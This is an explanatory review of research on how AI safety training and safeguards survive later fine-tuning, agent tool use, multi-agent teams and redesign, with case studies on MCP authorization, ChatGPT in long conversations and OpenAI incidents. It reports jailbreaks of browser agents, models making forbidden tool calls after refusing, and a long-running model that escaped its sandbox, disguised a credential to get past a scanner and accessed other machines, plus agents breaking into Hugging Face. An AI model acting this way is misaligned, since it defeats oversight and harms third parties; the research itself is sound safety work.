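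These experiments have limits. The researchers trained most of the models only once, used an artificial trading world, and relied on public methods that are probably less effective than those the leading companies use internally. But the main result held in three models of different sizes.

Teaching a model safe behaviour early doesn't necessarily protect it either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This kind of narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, and it did so in every model, including the one trained throughout on text about well-behaved AI. By contrast, after harmless fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the models made about as many bad choices as before.

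### Why some lessons lasted

Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting effect with a method similar to the one that failed for Baines and colleagues. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate test, they trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and the versions previously trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout.

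The crucial difference is probably what the later training rewarded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this test was about avoiding harm, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while the 164 examples in the trading world pushed in the opposite direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They studied their own company's models using its private training data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

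OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test in which later training pushed the model neither toward safe behaviour nor away from it. Researchers midtrained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. They then trained it to reason about math, code and similar subjects, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the documents still made a difference, though a smaller one. In more realistic tests, including some in which the model acted as an agent, a model trained on documents about good AIs did about as well overall as one trained on documents about bad AIs.

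In the chat tests, though, both models did at least as well as a model that was not trained on the documents, and sometimes much better. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make AI safety more prominent to the model, however the AI in the story behaves. If so, midtraining could have some benefit without teaching the model the intended lesson.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares models that learned about safety in midtraining with ordinary models, while reducing the amount of safety data in later fine-tuning. The ordinary models became less safe as this data ran out, but the safety of the midtrained models stayed stable. This matters because a team that fine-tunes a model for a new task may not think to include any safety examples.

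*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that safety text in the last part of pretraining helped a model keep its tendency to refuse requests during later training. After the first step of post-training, in which models imitated example conversations, the model with the safety text refused no more requests than one without it. But when the models were trained further, either on pairs of better and worse answers or with reinforcement learning, the model with the safety text kept much more of its tendency to refuse. The safety text had to come last to have this effect, and the effect faded as that last part became a smaller share of pretraining. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

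In this experiment, a test after the first step of post-training would have missed a real benefit. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a test before post-training made a benefit look larger than it was. In both cases, the developer would have had to finish training the model to find out how large the benefit really was.

Midtraining can also slow later damage without preventing it. In an appendix, Baines and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that used midtraining to teach a model a developer's rules and the reasons behind them. They used Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, and measured how often it misbehaved as an agent. When 2 percent of the later examples contradicted the rules, the midtrained model misbehaved 31 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a model without midtraining. With 20 percent contradictory examples, the midtrained model misbehaved 67 percent of the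 time, the same rate as before any of this training. A newer model, Qwen3, did not return to its starting rate until 80 percent of the examples were contradictory.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for harmful examples before fine-tuning. Their midtraining documents explained that bad behavior belongs only in a special mode with an invented name. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a note saying it was in that mode, and tested it without the note. This cut the rate of risky advice from 49 to 21 percent in a model with 120 billion weights, but it didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. A simpler method did better overall. The researchers told the model during fine-tuning to give dangerous advice, so that it had less reason to treat the behavior as its normal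 character. A developer who can do that has little need for the earlier preparation.

The results conflict much less once they are sorted by what the model learned afterwards:

| What later training taught | Study | What happened to the earlier lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The same behavior | Kutasov and colleagues | It survived and the model kept improving |
| Harmless math or code | Sam and colleagues, Tice and colleagues | It mostly survived, though the best start date could change |
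| Reasoning, with no safety training | OpenAI | It survived mainly on questions close to the documents |
| Tasks that fit two motives | Baines and colleagues | It survived imitation but faded under reinforcement learning |
| A few examples of the opposite | Baines and colleagues | It mostly disappeared in one setting and weakened in another |
| Harmful advice on one subject | Tice and colleagues | It gave no meaningful protection |

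The studies also measured different skills, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, picking the better of two written answers, and hiring the right crew. A training method could easily help with one and not the others. Nobody has yet taught a single behavior at several points in training, using the same amount of material each time, and then put every model through each kind of later training in the table. Until someone does, the evidence that teaching a behavior early makes it harder to erase will remain much weaker than the comparable evidence about suppressing knowledge.

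### Who changes the model next

For Furrow's company, when safety training starts may matter less than who trains the model next. Suppose the company teaches the model to ask a farmer before spending more than $500. A year later, another team fine-tunes the agent on successful purchases to make it better at finding bargains. In a few hundred of those purchases, nobody asked the farmer because the price was about to rise. This fine-tuning could teach the agent to skip asking, even though the team didn't mean to change the safeguard and the agent may still state the rule correctly when asked.

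The company could search the new examples for large purchases made without approval and remove them, or add examples in which the agent asks first and loses the bargain. Both take far less work than retraining the model from scratch. After every round of training, the company should also test the agent on orders where the cheapest option breaks the rule. It couldn't learn whether the agent puts the rule or the bargain first from orders where the two agree, just as the trading clerk couldn't learn which motive to follow from the 8,192 ambiguous assignments.

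## Tests of old safeguards after the system around them has changed

A safeguard can stop covering a risk even if nobody retrains the model. If the developer gives the model a browser or splits its job among several copies, refusals it learned in chats have to cover purchases, emails and database searches. Several research groups have kept the model the same, changed the system around it and measured how much protection remained. These tests are the main experimental evidence for the risk of acting early. They measure roughly what ρ stood for in Tewari's model, the share of an early investment that survives a redesign.

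### From chatbot to agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks in two forms, one for chat and one for a browser agent. In one chat task, a user asks for an email persuading someone to share their social security number. In the browser version, the model has to write the email to a particular person in a webmail page. Before anyone tried to trick it, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 of the tasks in chat and 74 as a browser agent. When people reworded the browser requests it had refused, the 74 rose to 98.

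Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 lost the least protection, attempting only 11 and 10 of the tasks as agents. But after rewording, the Opus agent attempted 40 tasks and the Llama agent attempted 73.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller loss when it compared multi-step agent tasks with similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 73 percent of the chat requests and 50 percent of the agent tasks, so it kept about 69 percent of its refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 95 to 89 percent, so it kept about 93 percent. By a slightly different measure, the same version of GPT-4o had kept only about 30 percent in the browser test. How much of a safeguard survives therefore depends on the new task as well as the safeguard.

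Newer models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools that could open confidential records in fields such as finance and law. Most requests used known tricks for getting around refusals. Claude made no forbidden tool call in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models.

Some models refused in writing but still made the forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 79 percent of the runs that ended with a refusal. It may sometimes have opened the records before deciding not to share them, which is better than sharing them. But a safety check that looked only at the final message would have counted all of these runs as safe.

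Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less, since it made no call at all in 74 percent of the runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 percent of the time. (That range partly reflects the design of the test, which in most of the fields counted any use of a data tool as a violation.)

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools. Between 10 and 52 percent of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. To judge how much protection carried over, we also need the rate for requests that the model hadn't refused in chat. The last column gives that rate, worked out from the published totals:

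| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

If a refusal in chat did not predict what the model would do with tools, the last two columns would match. Qwen's are fairly close, so its safeguard failed almost completely. Llama and Gemma were about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat, so their safeguards partly carried over.

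Command R used a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama. A model that seldom acts will look safe in a test made up entirely of harmful requests, so a developer has to include harmless ones to find out whether the safeguard is detecting harm or the model is failing to do ordinary tasks too.

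These five models are small or fairly old. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests along with the tools, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. But other tests had similar results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites one in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6 percent of malicious tasks, though the same model had refused all of them on its own.

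### Why refusals don't cover actions

Developers have trained models to refuse mainly by using short conversations in which the harm is in the text. An agent reads long web pages and a record of its own earlier steps, and the harm may come from a click. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both differences matter, but their experiment suggests that length isn't the main one. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Google's Gemini 1.5 became more likely to help.

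The kind of action seems to matter more. Most of the failures by the Claude, Llama and o1 agents came from tasks that cause harm through a series of steps, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. Each step looks ordinary, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful sentences may not refuse any of them. The researchers add that nobody can foresee every use of an agent before releasing the model, and this is the basic difficulty with building such a safeguard early.

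To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues measured a signal inside the models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is closely related to refusing. The signal was weaker in the tool version of four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90 percent of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34 percent of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. A stronger boost removed nearly all of Llama's and Mistral's unsafe calls, but also 87 to 90 percent of their calls on harmless requests. The weakened signal therefore explains part of the failure, but strengthening it mostly replaces unsafe actions with needless refusals.

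Having a model reason before it acts can make it refuse more often. In *AgentHarm*, telling the model to describe its planned tool calls before making them raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49 to 62 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85 to 93 percent. A vaguer instruction to think step by step made almost no difference. A model can also recognize the danger and still not refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira used a rough keyword program to sort 254 unsafe runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 222 of them, the program found that the model's written reasoning had identified the trick before the model went ahead. In one run, Claude decided to rely on the tools' own access controls to determine whether the user had permission.

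A monitor that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm. But such safeguards depend on the model still reasoning in writing, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

New kinds of input cause a similar problem for filters. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that a simple chatbot gives attackers one route, from the user's message to the model's answer, and that memory, tools and richer interfaces each add more. Suppose Furrow starts accepting photos and voice messages. The old filter reads only typed text, so it will miss a request in a photo of a handwritten note unless the company converts the note to text first. The model's own refusals might still work, since the request means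 the same thing in either form, but the company would have to test them with photos and recordings.

### When safety training did carry over

Safety training on conversations has sometimes carried over well to agents. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method that trains a model only on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas. On Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether agents choose harmful actions, the average rate of misconduct fell from 79.1 percent to 3.8 percent with one version of the method and 9.0 percent with another. Needless refusals stayed low. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results by training Claude on advice about other people's dilemmas.

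*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

The difference may come from what the training teaches. *SIGMA* rewards a model partly for following a written set of principles. When the researchers removed that reward and kept only a scoring rubric, the training still reduced harm on *AgentHarm* tasks but didn't help on Agentic Misalignment. Training on examples close to the test isn't enough either. When Anthropic trained a model on dilemmas similar to those in its own agent test, the model did better on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior.

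Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to help more. In another experiment, Anthropic gave models documents setting out different values, then fine-tuned the models on identical examples about cheese. Each model applied the values from its own documents to subjects the examples hadn't covered, such as art and transportation. A developer training a safeguard before the product's final shape is clear should probably teach principles along with refusals. The safeguard could still fail, since Baines and colleagues' trading clerk had learned its charter well and still broke it after a few contrary examples.

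A developer can also train the agent itself. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents kept 84 percent of their safety gains when researchers later trained them to be more helpful. The researchers had expected a large loss, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

### Updating an old safeguard

If a safeguard only partly carries over, the developer may be able to repair it without much work. Cartagena and Teixeira added three sentences to the models' instructions, telling them to check that each action was authorized, to leave personal data alone without permission and to explain any refusal. All six models improved. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 80 to 95 percent for Claude and from 31 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2. Gupta and colleagues tested safety reminders on requests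 that each model had refused in chat. The reminders cut Gemma's unsafe calls from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 percent.

These instructions may work partly by bringing back refusals the model learned in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues told models to refuse anything malicious or illegal, then attacked them with a standard trick. GPT-4o's refusal rate under attack rose from 14 to 89 percent. Mistral Large 2, which had refused almost nothing to begin with, still had a refusal rate of zero. If that explanation is right, the early training was still useful after the redesign. But Mistral may simply have given the developer's instructions less weight than the attacker's.

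The cost model assumed that a company pays 1.2 to remove and rebuild a misplaced safeguard. If an update costing 0.1 restores it instead, the expected cost of acting early falls from 1.72 to 1.06, below the 1.60 for a company that waits and is certain to follow through. The 1.06 is a best case, because GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in 27 percent of the runs after its update, and a company won't update a safeguard if it hasn't noticed that the old one stopped working.

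### From one agent to a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of nine on the same programming jobs. Both setups used the same Claude model and much the same tools. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software can meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for at most 14. The test therefore shows which goal is given up.

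With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a team will be safe on one job because it was safe on another, or because its model is more capable.

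Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the finished software on real data less often, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm when they noticed it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news job, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

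The programmers weren't disobeying anyone, since developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task. An agent that rewrites other people's work can also do damage. If Furrow's company split its assistant into a product finder, a price checker and a buyer, the buyer could easily assume that one of the others had asked the farmer about an expensive order.

The researchers tried many ways to close the gap:

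| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each part of the work | No reliable improvement |
| Reviewers also look for safety problems in the whole system | No reliable improvement |
| A group chat for all nine agents | Some improvement on sepsis for two models, unreliable on news |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Didn't close the sepsis gap |
| The manager writes a safety document | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
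| One programmer is responsible for safety and may change any file | Worked for three models on sepsis, uneven for the other two |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | The most reliable, though Opus 4.6 still trailed by 8 points on news |

The safety lead made the team more likely to test the whole product and repair it. The document didn't change how often the team tested, but it apparently made the programmers more cautious with their own parts of the product.

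All of this assumes that the single agent made the right choice between lives and money, which is reasonable for sepsis but less obvious for other conflicts. The study also covers only Claude models. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting around sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 scored worse on ethics than a single agent, while most of the other models showed smaller gaps. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's and, like the three added sentences, required no retraining.

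## Four documented cases of safeguards added late

A researcher can add three sentences to a test agent's instructions in a minute, and nobody else has to change anything. Retrofitting a product in use is harder, because customers and other companies have built on the old design and some of the harm may already have happened. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough public documentation to trace a retrofit from the original design to the problems that remained afterward. One involves a shared standard for connecting models to tools, and the other three involve OpenAI.

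### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared set of rules for how AI applications use outside tools and data. A client inside the AI application sends requests to a server, a program that offers tools such as searching a database or sending an email. If a farm supplier ran an MCP server for taking orders, Furrow and any other assistant could connect to it without custom software.

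The first version of MCP had no framework for authorization, or deciding which client may use which tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the protocol's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* likewise describes early users who downloaded servers and ran them locally. A program on your laptop runs under your account, so the operating system already provides much of the protection against strangers.

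That was a sensible reason to wait, but it didn't apply to everything the first version allowed. The Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025 mentions replacing an earlier method of connecting over the web, which means developers could already put a server on the internet with the first version. The gap opened as more developers did so.

The protocol's maintainers added a framework in March 2025 and have revised it three times since:

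| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with a recommendation that clients be able to register automatically |
| June 2025 | Servers check passes that a separate authorization server issues, and clients must name the server they want a pass for |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves through a published document, with automatic registration as a fallback |
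| July 2026 | Clients must keep separate credentials for each authorization server and check its identity when the reply includes it; automatic registration is on its way out |

OAuth is the usual way to let a program use your account on another service without giving the program your password. You log in to the service and approve the request, and the program receives a token, a temporary pass.

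According to its changelog, the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) classified MCP servers as resource servers, which check tokens, and gave clients a way to find the authorization server that issues them. The revision also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, to prevent a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another one.

Later revisions responded partly to experience. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the July 2026 requirements to lessons from earlier failures, including "confused deputy" attacks, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access.

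One part of the retrofit, automatic registration, went from recommended to deprecated in 16 months. It let any client sign itself up with an authorization server, which was convenient because nobody could register every desktop app and coding tool by hand. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found flaws in how 96.6 percent of them handled it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, it remains available for compatibility, and a new policy gives deprecated features at least twelve months before removal.

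The Agentic AI Foundation writes that the July 2026 changes introduced no fundamentally new ideas, since OAuth developers had recognized them for many years. That weakens the argument that the maintainers couldn't have included these safeguards in the first version because someone still had to invent them. But they still had to choose among established methods, and even in March 2025, with some experience of remote servers, they recommended one they later dropped. Requiring some kind of credential on any server open to the internet would have been a safer early choice, because it didn't depend on which method they eventually chose.

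Nobody has published a figure for the total work the retrofit took, and people who hadn't designed the protocol did much of it. In Microsoft's *Building a Secure MCP Server with OAuth 2.1 and Azure AD* (2026), an engineer recalls a customer who asked for a server that was "secure and fast". Authorization was still evolving, and the work was much more involved than the team expected.

Adoption is also incomplete. WorkOS (2026) reports that many developers still don't name the intended server when requesting a token, although the protocol has required this since June 2025, and that many servers don't check that a token was meant for them. Authorization as a whole remains optional, as it was in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), although some accounts call it mandatory. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists further gaps, including how to identify an individual agent, authorize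 each request separately and keep an audit trail. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in pointing out what the protocol lacks, but readers can easily confirm in the specification that authorization is optional.

### Why two scans of MCP servers disagree

Researchers scanned the internet twice in 2026 to find out how many servers had safeguards. Zhou and colleagues reported in May that 40.55 percent of 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication. In August, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported that 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth. The two figures measure different things in different samples, so they don't show that security got worse between the reports.

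Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected devices. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept those that replied properly. In a check of 100 of these servers, only one was not an MCP server. Of the servers they kept, 3,233 had no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

Padilla's figure for servers without OAuth includes those that use a fixed key, which still keeps out people who don't have it. By the same measure, about 70 percent of the servers in the earlier scan also lacked OAuth.

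The samples account for at least some of the remaining difference. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers over four runs in July. The full audit covered 414 of them and left out servers that rejected all the test messages. According to the paper's ethics statement, testing covered only servers that anyone could reach without authentication. A sample chosen that way will contain few servers with OAuth, even if OAuth is common elsewhere.

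| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers lacking OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |
| Servers needing no credential | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 in one run (23%) |

Padilla's sample looks safer on the second measure, but that comparison isn't exact either. Padilla counted servers whose tools worked without a credential, and some servers may list their tools to anyone but require a credential to run them. The scans therefore can't show whether security improved or worsened between May and August.

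They do show that many operators hadn't added the safeguard more than a year after the framework appeared. How much that matters depends on what the servers hold. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone look up more than 5,000 customer records. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the host computer and required no authentication. Many servers are also short-lived, and 193 of the 464 in one run had disappeared three days later.

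Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth in depth and found at least one flaw in every server, 325 in total. This sample probably leans toward weaker servers, because they couldn't test another 316 that had strict company access controls.

Padilla blames the defaults, since the standard setup command produces an open web server and developers have to add authentication separately. Padilla proposes making OAuth the default, so that developers would have to turn it off deliberately. This fits the cost model's emphasis on follow-through, because even after the framework was written, each of thousands of operators could still forget to use it.

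### ChatGPT in long conversations

Users can change a system's shape by using it in a new way. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the safeguards the company had built for people in distress. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct people to crisis hotlines. Classifiers blocked answers that broke the rules, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions.

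These safeguards worked best in common, short exchanges. In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when someone first expressed suicidal thoughts, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Furrow's message filter had the same weakness in a much less serious setting, but here the model's own training was also becoming less effective.

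OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness over time, and that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm. It didn't describe a decision to wait. The post followed what the company called heartbreaking recent cases, including a teenager's suicide that led to a lawsuit. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as the teenager did.

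OpenAI started with measures outside the model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week later, promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and chat history, and be notified if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it had found followed safety rules more consistently. By October, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) listed parental controls among OpenAI's measures for families, while a system for predicting whether a user was under 18 was still in development.

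Parental controls could arrive quickly because they didn't require a new model. But they help only families that link their accounts, and they do nothing for adults. They also don't stop safety training from becoming less effective in a long conversation, though a parent may find out sooner that something is wrong.

Conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent are rare, so a notification system can easily raise more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have them, or 1,500 in every million. If a detector caught 90 percent of those users and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000. An early safeguard that flagged any worrying word would have wrongly flagged many more.

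The October post also announced an updated model. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable on a new set of long conversations. The company had chosen conversations in which a model was especially likely to fail, so reliability in ordinary use should be higher. The answers were also hard to judge, since the mental health experts who rated them agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

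In May 2026, OpenAI added measures that track risk as it builds up. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained the model to connect the two within a conversation. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, so that the connection can also be made across conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

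OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations, and reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The post doesn't give the rates before or after. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, at most two-thirds were safe beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the previous October's 95 percent unless the tests differed, and they apparently did. The October chart covered long conversations in which someone asked for instructions, while the May tests covered conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. A company can do very well on a known failure and still have much to fix in a closely related one.

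The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contained mistakes. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests the safeguard didn't make ChatGPT worse at other things.

OpenAI hasn't published what this work cost. The summaries came almost nine months after the admission, and more than 170 clinicians had contributed by October. A safeguard that connects conversations also reduces privacy, because it has to keep notes on people when they are most vulnerable. The measures so far cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may extend them to biology and hacking, where someone could also spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking chats.

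### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI found the next gap in its safeguards before releasing the product. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring.

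The existing controls dealt with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This had been adequate partly because earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while the new model often kept trying.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its work.

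In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking steps one at a time didn't reveal the model's goal.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

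- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.
- It made long runs easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

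This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts and tested the monitor on the kinds of failure that had inspired it. The missed cases were also "low severity" partly because of luck. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every program it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it logged in to other machines in its user's part of the system without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees.

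OpenAI doesn't say how much the retrofit cost. Employees lost access for a time, and the first version of the monitor interrupted them more than necessary. The publication on GitHub couldn't be undone. Staff closed the entry quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The early release of a training trick hurt nobody, but if a model had published customer records, the mistake would have been just as hard to correct.

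OpenAI argues from this that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, because test conditions never fully match real use. It concludes that a developer should give a few people access, watch closely, keep the ability to stop, and turn whatever goes wrong into better tests before expanding access. As evidence, OpenAI reports that when models improved on tests based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in actual use.

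The argument resembles Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct. It also fits the research on old safeguards in new systems, which found that a model's refusals in chat often didn't predict what it would do with tools. A developer that can't predict a failure is better off discovering it in a small group of employees than among a million customers.

But limited use is a safe way to learn only if it stays limited, and in this case the model got out of its sandbox. The general kind of failure was also less surprising than the details, because Kumar and colleagues had found in 2024 that browser agents often carried out harmful tasks made up of ordinary-looking steps. OpenAI could have built a basic check on whole runs before giving anyone access, then used the trial to improve it. That would have been close to the preparation plan in the cost model.

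### OpenAI's training pause

Even limited trials depend on someone monitoring the right runs. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at four other services. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

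OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's existing monitoring had focused on employees' use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which the company considered the riskiest. It did not monitor other training runs and tests, including some in which models could use tools.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had tools for detecting what a model intended to do but hadn't applied them to this test because it had underestimated the system, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site. In terms of the three dates for a safeguard, OpenAI had designed and installed the tools but hadn't switched them on for this test.

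Some monitoring did work, but nobody acted on its alerts in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on June 27. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), another internal alert came on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI published its account of how monitoring had made the long-running model safer the same day. It later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

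A second reason for the pause was that OpenAI determined on August 7 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also postponed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet and reduced programs' permanent access. It also began using its main methods for teaching good behavior at more stages of training.

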